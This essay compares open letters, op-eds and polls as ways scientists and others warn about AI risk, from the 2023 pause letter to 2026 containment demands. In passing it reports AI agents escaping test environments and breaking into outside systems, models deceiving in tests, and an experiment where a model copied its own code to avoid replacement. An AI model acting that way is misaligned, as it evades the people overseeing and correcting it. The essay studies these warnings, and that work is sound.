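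The organisers kept the shared text narrow but let signatories add personal comments, and 70 had done so by the end of the first day. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies had to coordinate to slow down. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. The comments show some of the disagreement that Struckman and Kupiec had to discover through interviews.

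Critics objected to the request itself. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down, and Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out that the companies "could just stop". The letter has a good answer to Sinofsky, which is that competition pressures each company not to slow down alone, so the signatories wanted a way to slow everyone at once. Catalini's objection is harder to answer. Better tools could help countries check that their rivals are keeping an agreement, but China would have to make the agreement first.

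By September, Amodei and Altman were calling for AI development to slow down (NPR, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, 2026), which went further than the July letter. Around the same time, six companies signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures. The letter may have contributed to both, but its influence is hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face attack and the other break-ins that companies disclosed over the summer.

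The letters suggest that willingness to sign depends on who would lose out if the demand were met, as well as on how much the text says. Amodei signed the extinction statement and *Pacing the Frontier*, neither of which required Anthropic to stop anything. The chief executives of the leading companies did not sign the pause letter or the superintelligence statement, which would have restricted their companies' main work. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, did sign the pause letter, but his company was best known for generating images and had less to lose from a halt to systems larger than GPT-4. A few letters cannot prove the pattern, but it is a reason to ask what the people who endorse a demand would lose if it were met.

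### Technical demands from scientists

The scientists who released the containment letter in October 2026 wanted companies to change how they test AI, and almost all of them worked outside those companies. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed it, told BetaKit that the group drafted it after talking to people in AI and computer security (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

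The letter responds to the incidents in which models escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) lists incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The signatories wanted developers to start using stronger containment immediately, including airgapping (disconnecting a system from the internet). They also wanted an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of failures. Companies would have to report every security incident involving a containment failure, and the reports would eventually become public.

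Hinton and Bengio signed again. The list also included people with direct links to government, such as Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, who lead the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme. Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of both Science articles, had recently joined the Canadian prime minister's advisory council on AI. The signatories came from 34 countries, although nearly 70 of the signatories were Canadian.

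A reader can support these demands without believing that AI might cause human extinction. Better containment is a sensible response even if, as LeCun argued, the incidents were mainly engineering failures. An advantage of writing about incidents that have already happened is that signatories need to agree only on what went wrong and how to prevent it, not on the future of AI.

Some officials had taken positions before the letter appeared. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, had floated an international "technology stability board" that would regulate testing and include a system for reporting incidents. His proposal resembles the scientists' but cannot have resulted from their letter. Four days before the letter, the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the bloc's AI Act was enough to address the risks from rogue AI, as Reuters reported in *Around 400 researchers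 call for international body to enforce safety standards*. It is too early to tell whether the letter has changed anyone's mind.

### A statement against one company

The Center for AI Safety recruited Amodei to sign the extinction statement in 2023. In November 2026 the center organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* against his company, Anthropic, the day before its shares began trading. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees.

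*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises an announcement in which the centre gave more detail. The centre said that Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as an advantage and had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause from its safety policy in February. It also accused the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The statement itself is too short to include evidence for these charges.

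The signatories disagree sharply about AI in general. They include Tegmark, Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. They united to criticise a company that they distrusted for different reasons, whereas the extinction statement united people by leaving out policy. Some also had interests in the industry. Igor Babuschkin, for example, had co-founded Elon Musk's xAI and was running another AI company. The website names about 90 signatories, not including Hinton, Bengio or Russell.

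The statement ends by urging people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power", but does not explain how. An investor might decide not to buy shares and a politician might propose new rules, though Verdon and Elmore would probably want very different ones.

It is also unclear who organised the statement. Its website lists contact addresses at the Center for AI Safety but names no author. The centre's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) opens by describing the centre as joining a coalition. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in the centre's newsletter, *AISN #86*, that the centre had led the statement.

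Anthropic's share sale went ahead the next day and raised more than $81 billion, a record for an initial public offering. The statement may still have led some investors to stay away.

### Comparing the counts

The number of signatures on an open letter can change quickly after the launch, so a count is useful only with a date. Frank (2026) reported in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, for the Swiss news site Watson, that *The MisAnthropic Statement* had about 430 signatures on the evening after it appeared. The total more than doubled over the next five days.

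| Letter | Signatures | Date of count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | More than 1,000 | March 2023 | Roose |
| Pause letter | More than 50,000 | May 2023 | Struckman and Kupiec |
| Extinction statement | More than 350 | 30 May 2023 | Roose |
| Superintelligence statement | Hundreds | 22 October 2025 | SiliconANGLE |
| Superintelligence statement | More than 850 | Soon after launch | Digital Watch |
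| *Pacing the Frontier* | 1,134 | 28 July 2026 | akrolsmir |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | More than 1,300 | About 1 August 2026 | Future of Life Institute |
| Containment letter | About 400 | 13 October 2026 | *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* |
| *The MisAnthropic Statement* | About 430 | 19 November 2026 | Frank |
| *The MisAnthropic Statement* | More than 1,000 | 24 November 2026 | Hiscott and Hendrycks |

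The totals are a poor guide to how much expert support each letter had. The pause letter's 50,000 signatures came largely from people who found it after the launch, while only employees of AI companies could sign *Pacing the Frontier*. The totals also leave out everyone who saw a letter and declined to sign. Signatures from 400 scientists would suggest broad agreement if the organisers had approached 500, but not if they had approached 10,000.

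Job titles give a little more information, but they can mislead. Two days after the pause letter's launch, the Future of Life Institute said that more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed. A chief executive may run a company with thousands of employees or none, and a professor may work in a field far from AI. Readers have to look at the names to judge how much expertise is behind a letter.

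## What warnings in newspapers and magazines can do

An op-ed usually has one author, who does not need to agree the wording with co-signers and so can include personal stories and demands that would divide a group. But the author has less control over the headline and pictures than the organisers of an open letter do, and faces any ridicule alone.

### What a single author can do

In *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development*, Bengio (2025) asked Time's readers to imagine driving their loved ones up an unfamiliar mountain road in thick fog, with no guardrails. He wrote that he had expected human-level AI to take decades, until the release of ChatGPT changed his mind in January 2023. Thinking about what a crash would do to his family then led him to redirect his career. He could not have included such a personal account in the longer Science article, because it has 25 authors.

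The story conveys uncertainty without a probability. A driver in fog has good reason to slow down even without knowing whether there is a cliff ahead. But Bengio assumes part of what he needed to show when he compares AI developers to this driver, because his critics doubt that developers know so little about what lies ahead.

Bengio also used the article to promote his own idea, Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals. It could block another AI's action if it estimated that the risk was too high. The same year, he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop AI that is safe by design. Op-ed authors often have a stake in the solution they recommend, and Bengio was open about his stake in this one.

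An op-ed can also respond to the week's news. *Rogue AI is already here*, which the AI researcher David Krueger published in Fortune in March 2026, built its case on three incidents from a three-week period. A group of co-authors would have had to agree quickly on what all three meant.

### What the editors decide

Opinion editors often publish authors who contradict one another. Seven months after Krueger's piece, Fortune published *The death of humanity* by the entrepreneur Stephen Messer (2026). Messer wrote that everyone who predicts humanity's death is "selling you something" and that a magical age is arriving instead. An opinion piece's publication therefore shows that an editor thought it worth reading, not that the outlet agrees with it.

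Editors usually write the headline, and many people read nothing else. Time has used two for Yudkowsky's op-ed. One was *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, which states what he wants. On Time's author page, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the headline is *The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough*, which sounds more like a disagreement about a letter.

Bengio's article about the mountain road changed more. A month after it appeared online, Time printed a version as *HOW TO MAKE AI SAFE* (Bengio, 2025). The online article opens with a family in a car, but the printed one opens with an experiment in which an AI model learned that a newer version would replace it and copied its own code onto the new version's computer. Either Bengio or his editors may have made the change. Both articles mention that the examples come from controlled experiments and had no major consequences.

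### Yudkowsky's worldwide halt

Yudkowsky's op-ed came out the same day as the pause letter, which he had refused to sign. He thought a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but he also thought the letter understated the danger. In his view, if anyone builds an AI much smarter than people under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth will die.

Yudkowsky argued that researchers do not know how to make an AI care about people and cannot read its intentions from the huge arrays of numbers inside it. An AI that did not care about people would have no reason to spare them if it had another use for their atoms. He expected such an AI to win any conflict with people, as a chess program beats a ten-year-old. It would not need a body to start acting in the physical world, because some laboratories will make proteins from DNA sequences that customers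 email to them. He warned that researchers who got the first such system wrong would not live to correct their mistake.

Critics can dispute several of these steps. Researchers may learn to control AI by working on weaker systems, so the first dangerous one would not be their first attempt. Intelligence may also help less than Yudkowsky supposed when a plan depends on money, factories and slow laboratory work. He believed he had good answers, but the op-ed is too short to contain them. He stated his conclusion with more confidence than its arguments support.

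AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its 2023 level, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. If it takes 30 years, a six-month pause would cover less than 2 per cent of that time.

Yudkowsky therefore called for a worldwide ban on large training runs, with no end date and no exceptions for governments or militaries. Countries would shut down the large clusters of chips that companies use to train AI, and track every such chip sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, at some risk of nuclear war.

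No broad coalition would have signed Yudkowsky's last demand, but it follows from his premises. If a single data centre could kill everyone, a treaty would fail if even one country could ignore it. In notes added over the next two days, he argued that all laws and treaties ultimately depend on force, and said he had wanted to be honest about what his plan would require. He admitted that striking a country that had never joined the agreement would be extraordinary, since most treaties bind only the countries that sign them. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

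Some readers thought he wanted to use nuclear weapons. He replied that he had meant conventional strikes, and that the nuclear risk would come from the other side's retaliation. The illustration may have encouraged the misunderstanding, since its file name on Time's author page suggests it is an animated mushroom cloud.

The op-ed also contains an email from Yudkowsky's partner about a daughter who had just lost a tooth. She wrote it on a day when she was also reading about GPT-4's test results, and she felt that everything was happening too fast. A journal would probably not print such an email. Including it makes it hard to doubt that Yudkowsky meant what he wrote, though that isn't evidence that he was right.

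### The question at the White House

Two days after the op-ed appeared, Peter Doocy of Fox News raised it at a White House briefing. He told the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, that an expert had predicted that "literally everyone on Earth will die" without an indefinite pause in AI development. According to the transcript in Mediaite's *Fox’s Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling*, people laughed, and laughed again when Doocy asked whether she would agree that this did not sound good. Jean-Pierre complimented him on his delivery, then said that the government had "a comprehensive process in place" and had published a blueprint on AI the previous October.

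The laughter is weaker evidence of contempt for the argument than it seems, because Doocy asked the question for comic effect and people may have been laughing at him as much as at the prediction. He then asked seriously, "It sounds crazy, but is it?" Jean-Pierre could have discussed the argument but went back to the blueprint, though she added that the government took the subject very seriously.

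Much of Yudkowsky's argument got lost in the exchange. Doocy left out the condition that the AI would have to be smarter than people. He also asked whether President Biden feared that AI could become self-aware, although Yudkowsky had written that the danger did not depend on consciousness. Jean-Pierre replied that the White House had seen "the letter", presumably the pause letter. *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means* (Asher, 2023), in the Independent, then attributed the letter to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works. Yudkowsky, one of the letter's best-known critics, therefore appeared to readers to belong to the group behind it.

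The op-ed prompted a question about AI killing everyone at a White House briefing within two days, which few scientific articles could do. But Doocy chose what to quote, and he naturally picked the most dramatic sentence.

### Hogarth's essay and his appointment

In another alarming piece, a Financial Times essay of April 2023, Hogarth warned that "God-like AI" might escape human control or understanding and make the human race obsolete or destroy it. In the extract published by Longreads, he described two paths to disaster, one that was already harming particular groups of people and one that could quickly affect all life on Earth.

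To explain the second path, Hogarth retold a story from a 2021 lecture by Stuart Russell. The United Nations asks a very capable AI to make the oceans less acidic. The UN knows that a badly worded goal could be dangerous, so it specifies that any by-products must be non-toxic and not harm fish. The AI invents a self-replicating catalyst that meets every condition, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone slowly dies.

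This is the same problem as the imperfect reward signals in the longer Science article, but readers can understand Russell's version without knowing how AI is trained. It shows how a careful request could go wrong, but not how likely this is. A sceptic might ask why anyone would release the catalyst without testing it in a tank first, or why such a clever machine would fail to realise that people want to breathe. Russell can answer the second question more easily, because a machine could know what people want without having it as a goal.

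According to Longreads, Hogarth wanted AI companies to invest more in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He also urged them to work together instead of racing, focus on safety and accept some government oversight. These requests were much milder than Yudkowsky's, and a company could have agreed to them without shutting anything down.

On 18 June the British government made Hogarth chair of its new Foundation Model Taskforce, reporting directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Foundation models are large general-purpose systems like those behind ChatGPT. The taskforce had an initial £100 million to research AI safety and help develop international standards, and its first job was to prepare for a global summit on AI safety.

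The order of events does not show that the essay caused Hogarth's appointment. The UK government's press release, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, does not mention the essay. It presents him as an authority who had co-written the annual State of AI report since 2018, founded a start-up and a venture capital fund, and had connections across the industry. The government had committed the £100 million in April, the month the essay came out, and a budget of that size probably took more than a few weeks to arrange. The essay could have brought Hogarth to a minister's attention, but officials could also have known him already from his report. An account from someone involved in the choice would be much better evidence than the dates.

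The appointment shows that writing about the destruction of the human race had not made Hogarth unacceptable to the government. It also brought him some of what he had asked for. The taskforce would fund safety research, and AI companies had promised it early or priority access to their models. But ministers also spoke of seizing the opportunities of AI and did not tell anyone to slow down.

Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. Newspapers do not normally ask contributors to do this, so readers of an investor's op-ed about AI should check what the author owns.

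### Who gets the space

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hogarth was an academic scientist, although Hogarth held a visiting professorship at University College London. Their op-eds show that editors will give space to someone with a striking argument and a long record in the subject, whether or not a university employs them. That can be good, since Yudkowsky began working on AI risk long before most computer science professors did.

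The disadvantage is that the outlet controls the short biography readers rely on. Time introduces Yudkowsky as a decision theorist many people regard as a founder of his field. This favourable description leaves out how many AI researchers accept his predictions. Two well-known cases also aren't enough to show how often editors prefer outsiders to scientists, and Time, at least, has given plenty of space to Bengio.

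### Bengio alone and in company

Bengio could have been blunt in *We're Not Ready for AI's Risks*, which Time published in December 2025, but he chose to begin with the benefits of AI, such as new drugs and better weather models, before turning to the dangers. Several developers had reported that their systems had crossed new thresholds for biological risk, meaning that, without safeguards, AI might help untrained people develop biological weapons. AI had also discovered many previously unknown software flaws that attackers could use, and some models had shown deceptive behaviour in tests. Some users had become so attached to chatbots that their mental health was at risk.

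Bengio linked to the extinction statement when he mentioned that AI could escape human control. Such a link lets an op-ed author draw on a group's authority without negotiating the rest of the text with the group.

He asked citizens to stay informed and help make laws about AI. He also wanted developers to build AI that is safe by design, instead of fixing problems after dangerous abilities emerge. He proposed no particular law, and he was "increasingly optimistic" that technical solutions were possible. He wrote the op-ed alone, and it asked for less than two earlier texts he had put his name to with others. The Science article 18 months earlier had made far more specific demands, and the superintelligence statement, which he had signed only seven weeks before the op-ed, called for a prohibition. The op-ed looks back over the events of 2025, which may partly explain its milder tone.

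On the day the superintelligence statement came out, Time also published a more specific warning by Bengio and Charlotte Stix, a specialist in AI governance. *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* (Bengio and Stix, 2025) described the AI that companies develop internally, often in private, as a serious threat to society. The statement was too short to discuss this problem, and readers can take the problem seriously without supporting a ban on superintelligence.

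In January 2026 Bengio still sounded hopeful, as the headline of Fortune's *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (2026) suggests. That summer, AI agents carried out break-ins. In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, published in Time on 9 September, Bengio (2026) called these incidents "a real-world preview" of losing control of AI. He and his co-authors had written in Science only that AI "may soon" pose new problems of control, but now he could point to events that had already happened. A week later he told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

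Bengio was more measured on his own website two days after the Time piece. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he wanted to ask why the agents had misbehaved before concluding what to do about it. A researcher can use an op-ed to raise the alarm and a blog post to explain the causes to readers who want more detail.

His most personal appeal came in October, in Transformer, an online publication about AI. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, Bengio (2026) addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admitted that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing research he loved. He argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that people who put safety first should leave the companies. He also wrote that no risk of catastrophe was acceptable,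 whereas in Science he and his co-authors had asked developers to keep risks within acceptable limits.

This demand is hard to defend because less careful people may make the decisions if the most careful employees leave. Bengio acknowledged that the staff had information and resources that outsiders lack, and said he was not judging those who stayed. He also had an interest in the outcome, since he told readers that LawZero needed people like them. LawZero already had money, including CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to The Korea Times.

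Five days later, Bengio signed the containment letter, which makes technical demands and doesn't repeat his recent call for some of the companies' staff to resign. He was even more restrained as chair of the International AI Safety Report, a review by many experts that makes no specific policy recommendations. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio: ‘The ball is in policymakers’ hands’* (2026) covered its latest edition. Bengio's bluntness seems to depend on who else must approve the text. It also seems to depend on recent events, since he wrote both of his Time pieces alone, nine months apart, and they differ sharply.

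### Is one voice easier to dismiss?

One argument for open letters is that critics can dismiss one person more easily than a large group. The reception of Yudkowsky's prediction fits this argument. Doocy could present it as the strange opinion of one unnamed expert, which would have been harder two months later, after hundreds of researchers and executives had signed the extinction statement.

The other two authors, Hogarth and Bengio, each wrote alone and had a very different experience. Hogarth was working for the British government about two months later. Bengio briefed the UN Security Council on the AI incidents within weeks of his September op-ed, and by his account Sam Altman and Dario Amodei gave speeches very similar to his. The council probably invited Bengio because of his reputation and the incidents, not because of an article in Time, but speaking alone had not made him easy to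 ignore.

The three authors differed in more important ways than how many people supported them. Yudkowsky predicted that everyone would die and was willing to bomb data centres to prevent it. Hogarth mostly asked companies to cooperate and spend more on safety. Bengio had a Turing Award, and by September 2026 he could also point to real incidents. All three op-eds were unusual in attracting attention. Newspapers print many warnings that no official ever mentions, and a lone author is probably more likely to be ignored than laughed at.

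The pause letter is a closer comparison, because it had more than a thousand signatures and came up at the same White House briefing. Jean-Pierre said that the government understood the signatories' concerns, and nobody laughed at them. She then said that a comprehensive process was already in place, the same answer she gave Doocy about Yudkowsky.

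## Who each warning reaches and whether readers are persuaded

People who learned of Yudkowsky's op-ed from the White House briefing heard little more than its most alarming sentence. An experiment in which people read a whole op-ed therefore reveals little about how a warning affects those who only hear about it through the news, so the two audiences need to be studied separately.

### Counting readers

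Publishers count subscriptions, copies and website visitors, mostly to attract advertisers. Science's official figures are old; its *2014 Media Kit Product Advertising* (2014) gives a weekly circulation from 2012. In the sales slides *The power of Science*, Mohammedi (2026) still claims that the journal has the largest paid circulation of any peer-reviewed general-science journal, but gives no number. Nature listed its subscriptions in a 2022 advertising sheet.

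The newspaper and magazine figures are more recent. Press Gazette's *Financial Times reports global revenue boost to 540m for 2024* takes the number of paying readers from the newspaper's accounts. TIME's *Press Room*, which is promotional, gives print figures for August 2026, and the magazine's media kit, *A century of Impact*, gives an older count of website visitors.

| Publication | Audience figure | Date | Source |
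|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 129,551 weekly circulation | December 2012 | Science |
| Science | More than 3.4 million website visitors a month | 2014 media kit | Science |
| Nature | 53,121 subscriptions, about half of them digital | 2022 | Nature |
| Nature | 6.8 million website users a month | 2022 | Nature |
| Time | 1.15 million print circulation, 1 million of it in the US | August 2026 | TIME |
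| Time | 22 million website visitors | January 2024 | TIME |
| Financial Times | 1.48 million paying readers, 1.35 million of them digital subscribers | 2024 | Press Gazette |

Outside auditors check some of these numbers. ABC's *Time Magazine* (2026), a certificate from the British circulation auditor, puts the magazine's international edition at 110,039 copies per issue in 2025. Time's own figures imply about 150,000 copies outside the United States. Rounding may explain the gap, or Time may be counting editions that the certificate leaves out.

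These figures don't measure how many people read a particular article. One library subscription to Nature can serve a whole university, while a private subscriber may never open the issue. Most visitors to a journal's website want a research paper, a news story or a job advertisement. Print circulation is irrelevant to an op-ed that appears only online. Surveys can make an audience look even larger. Time claims a print audience of 15.4 million in its media kit, based on a survey that counted everyone who said they had read the magazine in print in the past month, including people who shared a copy.

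The readership of Time's AI newsletter, *In the Loop*, may be a better guide to how many of the magazine's readers follow AI closely. The newsletter has 25,000 subscribers and an open rate of 28.6 per cent, so about 7,000 people open each issue.

Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, tried to estimate the readership of a single op-ed. They started with the New York Times's circulation of about 2.1 million and the newspaper's internal survey, which found that 95 per cent of readers looked at the opinion section. They then guessed that these readers read at most one in four of the day's op-eds, which gave about 507,000 readers. The same method gave only 54,000 for Newsweek. These estimates depend heavily on the guess. If readers read one op-ed in 20, the New York Times figure falls to about 101,000.

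### How an open letter finds an audience

An open letter has no subscribers and doesn't appear beside other articles that draw readers, so it depends on news coverage. This is one reason to recruit famous signatories. A statement signed by both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice is newsworthy even to a reporter with little interest in superintelligence.

Journal articles and op-eds also benefit from news coverage, but they have some direct readers without it. A very short letter has the advantage that a newspaper can print all of it. People who never visit the Center for AI Safety's website can still read the full 22-word extinction statement in a news story, while a reporter covering the four-page Science article by Bengio and colleagues has to choose a few sentences.

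The extinction statement contains no reasons, so any reasons in a news story about it come from the people the reporter interviews, one of whom may be a critic. People who read about the same letter in different newspapers may therefore have read quite different arguments. Adding up the circulations of the newspapers that covered a letter would not give the size of its audience, because the total would include everyone who skipped the story and count some people several times.

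### What happens to people who read an op-ed

Coppock, a political scientist at Yale, and his two co-authors ran two experiments to find out whether op-eds change minds. In the first, they recruited 3,571 people through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people are paid for small online tasks, and divided them at random into six groups. Five groups each read a different op-ed and the sixth read nothing. Everyone then answered the same questions about the subjects of all five op-eds. Because the groups were random, an op-ed probably caused any large difference between its readers and the people who read nothing. The average size of that difference is the treatment effect.

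All five op-eds were real and argued for libertarian positions. One argued that passengers should pay more of the cost of Amtrak, the American passenger railway, another called for a flat income tax, and a third called for vouchers to replace government-run health care for veterans. The fourth defended Wall Street, and the fifth defended scientists who question alarm about climate change. The researchers kept the newspapers' logos, fonts and bylines. Most people spent two to four minutes reading.

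For the second experiment, the researchers emailed 32,498 people they regarded as political or policy professionals, including journalists, congressional staff, law professors and bankers. They offered no payment because many officials cannot accept gifts. About 7 per cent (2,181 people) took part. The researchers dropped the climate op-ed from this experiment to keep the groups large enough.

The main question on each subject had a seven-point scale. The table gives the treatment effects in points on that scale.

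| Op-ed | Public | Elites |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Flat tax | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Veterans' health care | 0.77 | 0.05 (too small to distinguish from zero) |
| Amtrak | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Climate | 0.43 | Not tested |

These are large effects for a few minutes' reading. When Coppock and colleagues combined several questions on each subject into a single score, the op-eds moved the public by an average of 0.52 standard deviations and the elites by 0.28. (Standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) Each op-ed had little or no effect on opinions about the other subjects, so readers seem to have responded to its particular argument. Republicans in the public sample moved further than Democrats, by 0.88 points against 0.58, but both moved towards the author's view.

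The researchers questioned people again ten days later, without showing them the op-eds again, and found that about half of the original effect had gone. They expected it to keep shrinking, but when they questioned the public sample after 30 days, it had hardly declined further. They suggested that an op-ed briefly brings certain considerations to mind and also gives readers information that stays with them. This explanation fits the results, but they proposed it afterwards and did not test it. They did not question the elites after 30 days, so the evidence for a month-long effect comes only from the public.

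The participant numbers and average effects given here come from *Errata*, a later list of ten corrections. The original text reported 3,567 members of the public and 2,169 elites, and rounded the average effects to 0.50 and 0.30. It also overstated how much faster the elites read. None of the corrections changes a conclusion.

### The price of changing a mind

Coppock and colleagues also estimated what it costs to change one person's mind. They divided the cost of an op-ed by the number of people it persuades, which is its readership multiplied by the share of readers who change their minds.

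To get that share, the researchers had to turn a scale into a yes-or-no answer. They counted a person as agreeing with the op-ed's author if that person scored above the median of the group that had read nothing. By that definition, half of the non-readers agreed. Reading an op-ed raised agreement by 20 percentage points among the public, to about 70 per cent, and by 12 points among the elites. The researchers had not chosen this cut-off in advance, and with a lower one the increases were only 13 and 6 points.

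In the researchers' most favourable case, an op-ed costs $5,000 to write and place and changes the minds of 20 per cent of its 400,000 readers, which works out at about 6 cents per person persuaded. In a more cautious case, the op-ed costs $50,000, roughly the price of a New York Times advertisement of the same size, and persuades 10 per cent of its 200,000 readers, at $2.50 per person persuaded. The researchers considered anything from 50 cents to $3 reasonable.

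These prices are based on the effect measured immediately after reading. If half of that effect disappears within ten days, each lasting change of mind costs twice as much, which is still cheap. A scientist who writes her own op-ed spends mainly time rather than money.

### Would a warning about AI do as well?

The participants read the op-eds because researchers gave them the text. In ordinary life, people skip articles with dull headlines or authors they dislike, and those who start reading may not concentrate. Coppock and colleagues therefore thought their estimates might be an upper bound. They cite an earlier study by Jerit and colleagues, in which newspaper stories had large effects on some attitudes in a laboratory. When the same team ran an experiment under ordinary conditions, only one of 17 measures showed a significant effect.

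The op-eds' subjects also differ from AI risk, since most concerned familiar institutions and policies, such as taxes and banks. Readers have less experience to judge a warning about AI by, so whether it persuades them may depend more on whether they trust the author. Scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote four of the op-eds. The institute also employed two of the three researchers and paid the participants, but it had agreed that the researchers could publish whatever they found. The researchers expected liberal or conservative op-eds to work similarly but did not test any.

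The climate op-ed is the most similar of the five to a warning about AI, because it concerns what scientists say about a future danger. It argued against alarm, and its readers became less likely to call climate change a crisis. If op-eds about AI work the same way, pieces that dismiss the danger, like Messer's in Fortune, can also persuade. Someone who reads both Bengio and Messer may end up with roughly the same view they had before.

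Even a persuasive op-ed has little effect on national opinion. Coppock and colleagues estimated that about 0.2 per cent of American adults read even the most successful opinion piece. If one in ten of those readers changes their mind, opinion across the country shifts by 0.02 percentage points, far too little for a poll to detect.

### Agreement with the extinction statement

Rethink Priorities, an American think tank, polled US adults about the extinction statement on 2 and 3 June 2023, days after its release. It used 2,407 responses from people recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies, and weighted the results to match the adult population. The poll found that 59 per cent agreed with the statement and 26 per cent disagreed. On a question about support rather than agreement, 58 per cent supported the statement and 22 per cent opposed it.

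The poll result was good news for the Center for AI Safety, but it does not show that the statement persuaded anyone. Respondents read the statement as part of the survey, and many may never have seen it before. Some may have held the same view for years. Others may have agreed because a sentence about preventing extinction sounds sensible and agreeing commits them to nothing. To measure persuasion, the pollsters would have needed to know what respondents thought beforehand, or to compare them with a similar group who had not seen the statement.

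The poll can be roughly compared with April, when Rethink Priorities also asked how much people worried about AI in their daily lives. The share who worried only a little or not at all fell from 71 per cent in April to 68 per cent in June, though the true change could have been zero. A randomly chosen adult in June had a 52 per cent chance of being more worried than one chosen in April, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. Even a clear rise in worry would have been hard to credit to the statement, because AI was in the news throughout those weeks.

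The same people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their average answer was 26 per cent, but half gave 15 per cent or less, and the most common answer was around 1 per cent. A reporter could therefore use the poll to write that Americans put the risk at either one in four or one in a hundred. Rethink Priorities recommended showing the whole range of answers, and doubted that all respondents understood exactly what their percentages implied.

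### Why some people disagreed

Rethink Priorities showed the statement to 1,101 new participants in a follow-up study, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, and asked them to explain their answers. The researchers sorted the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed into themes, and one explanation could fit several themes.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
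|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The statement's wording is probably one reason for the most common objection. It places AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, and many people replied that AI was less serious than either. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Someone who thinks this might still support rules for AI. Others mentioned climate change, which the statement leaves out. People younger than the median age were more likely than older people to say that other problems mattered more (43 per cent compared with 28 per cent).

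Several of the other objections need an explanation that fits in a journal article or an op-ed but not in one sentence. Some people thought AI could do only what its programmers told it to do. One person did not see why people couldn't just switch off a dangerous computer. Another pointed out that Siri could not even take dictation reliably.

But good answers might not change these people's minds. Rethink Priorities acknowledged that people do not always know why they hold an opinion, and that someone may drop one objection and find another. The study did not weight responses to match the population, so the percentages describe only its participants. Some of the objections may have become less common since AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026.

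### Jobs and children before extinction

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. Their paper, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and the least compelling.

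Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Existential risk came last, but this kind of test only ranks themes against each other, so the six themes could all have been effective or all useless. The researchers did not measure anyone's opinion before and after reading a message, or check whether anyone later signed a petition. They also tested only three messages about extinction, a small sample of what someone could say about it. The wording of one message can matter a great deal, since a single unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme.

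The authors had an interest in the result. Two worked for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, one for the campaign agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They recommend that campaigners start with jobs and children and then press for rules, such as independent audits, that would also reduce catastrophic risks, and the ranking supports this strategy. But they take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail.

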